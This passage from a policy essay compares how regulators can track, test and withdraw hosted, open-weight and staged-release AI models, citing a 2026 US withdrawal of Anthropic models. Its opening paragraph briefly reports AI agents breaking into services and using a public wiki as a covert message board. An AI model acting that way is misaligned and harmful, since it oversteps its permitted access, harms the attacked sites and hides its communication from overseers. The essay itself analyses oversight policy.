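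Later incidents raised the same question. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had an incident report. Regnier wouldn't say when the report had arrived. On 11 September researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. In November, almost four months after the Hugging Face break-in became public, the AI Office was still collecting basic facts. The Commission's questions that month included how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

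Release information would have done little to help an investigator here, because the model with the broadest confirmed role was the internal one that Andrš discusses. That model may have no release date or distribution channel. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes whether the Act covers it as an open question in the Commission's investigation of both companies. Outsiders could study the attack from the victim's side, but OpenAI had the records of its models' activity and controlled the servers they ran on.

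### The US withdrawal of June 2026

The clearest test of whether a government can force the withdrawal of a released model came from the United States. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

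The withdrawal worked because Anthropic hosted the models. The public had been able to use Fable 5 for three days, and after that nobody could send it a new request for 19 days. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order would have come too late to stop people from using copies they had already downloaded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets over 3 million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day. At that rate, Fable 5 would have had about 300,000 downloads before 12 June, and a popular new model would probably spread faster in its first days. Some of those downloads would be automatic or repeated, but anyone who kept a copy could make more.

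Easy withdrawal also harms people who have done nothing wrong. The order took Mythos 5 away from security teams using it to repair software, and Europeans lost both models because of a decision in Washington. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). Anthropic's hearing before a European Parliament committee on 14 July covered US control over access to frontier models, White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Cornelißen advises software teams to build products that can switch to another model, including one they host themselves. For these teams, open weights have the advantage that they cannot be recalled.

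The limits on GPT-5.6 show that a government can also act by asking a company to release a model to a smaller group first. This is less disruptive than withdrawing a model that businesses already use. But outsiders can't judge whether the government applies the same standard to every company, because it hasn't explained what it requires. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information.

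### What could replace the missing records

Testing before release is the most direct substitute for monitoring an open-weight model afterwards. A government could use a 30-day period like the American one to repeat the developer's worst-case tests and try to remove the safeguards. The period would matter more for a downloadable model than for one offered through an API, because it would be the last chance to stop the model's distribution. Thirty days is short for studying a large model, and testers can't anticipate every tool that people will later combine with it.

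Governments could also place duties on the websites that distribute models and the companies that run them for others. These businesses have some of the information the developer no longer has, but they aren't normally providers under the AI Act, so the Commission can't use Articles 91 to 93 against them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires sites that store users' files to let people report illegal content, but a general-purpose model retrained to stop refusing requests isn't necessarily illegal.

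A model-sharing site could keep the hashes of files that a regulator has ordered off the market, block exact copies, and warn account holders who had downloaded the files. It could also require uploaders to name the model they started from. These measures would make dangerous versions harder to find by accident, and a warning could reach companies that would install a correction if they knew about it. They would not stop a determined person, who could alter the file or use another site. Tse and colleagues note that TC260, a Chinese standards body, recommends closer cooperation between open-source developers and their communities on disclosing risks and prohibiting dangerous uses.

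Hosting companies could do more, because they see requests. A regulator could require them to keep basic security records, investigate serious misuse, and report it to the authorities and the original developer. The same reports could include the monthly user counts that Röttger and colleagues proposed. These duties would restore much of the lost visibility for businesses that rent access to open models, but would reduce the privacy that leads some customers to choose these models. They would not cover people who run a model on their own machines, and strict rules could push more users, including the worst ones, to do the same. Applying the duties only above a certain number of users would spare small hosts and hobbyists.

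Incident databases can collect cases from victims, police and researchers however the model was distributed. They are most useful if each entry records the model, the version, the distribution channel and how the investigator identified them. Identifying the model can be difficult because people running an open-weight model can omit or remove labels that mark its output. An entry with the evidence and the uncertainty included, such as "probably a modified Qwen model, from files on the suspect's laptop", is more useful than a guess recorded as fact.

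Regulators can't judge how risky a model is from an incident database alone. For example, a hosted model with 40 recorded incidents and 10 million users has a recorded rate of 4 per million users. An open-weight model with 10 recorded incidents and an unknown number of users could have a higher or lower true rate, and investigators have probably missed more of its incidents. Regulators would need estimates of user numbers from hosts to make even a rough comparison.

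The table compares what a regulator can find out and do under each method. The entries for staged release apply while the model is still hosted. Once the weights are public, the open-weight column applies.

| | Hosted access | Open-weight release | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Account records, but not the people behind a customer's app | Download counts and hosts' records; private users unknown | Near-complete list while the group is small |
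| Uses | Logs, unless someone has deleted them or another company holds them | Hosts' logs and whatever people make public | Logs and participants' reports, from users unlike the general public |
| Versions | The host knows which version answered; outsiders may not | Hashes identify the original files; altered copies are hard to trace | The developer knows which group has which version |
| Incidents | The developer can find them in its logs | The developer depends on someone else identifying the model | Few accounts to check; contracts can require reports |
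| Independent testing | Needs an account or formal access, and a check that the version is the public one | Anyone with suitable computers can test the files, with or without safeguards | Needs access to the version at each stage |
| Correction and withdrawal | One change reaches all users; existing outputs remain | Users choose whether to update; removal stops only new downloads from that site | The developer can correct the model or return to a smaller group |
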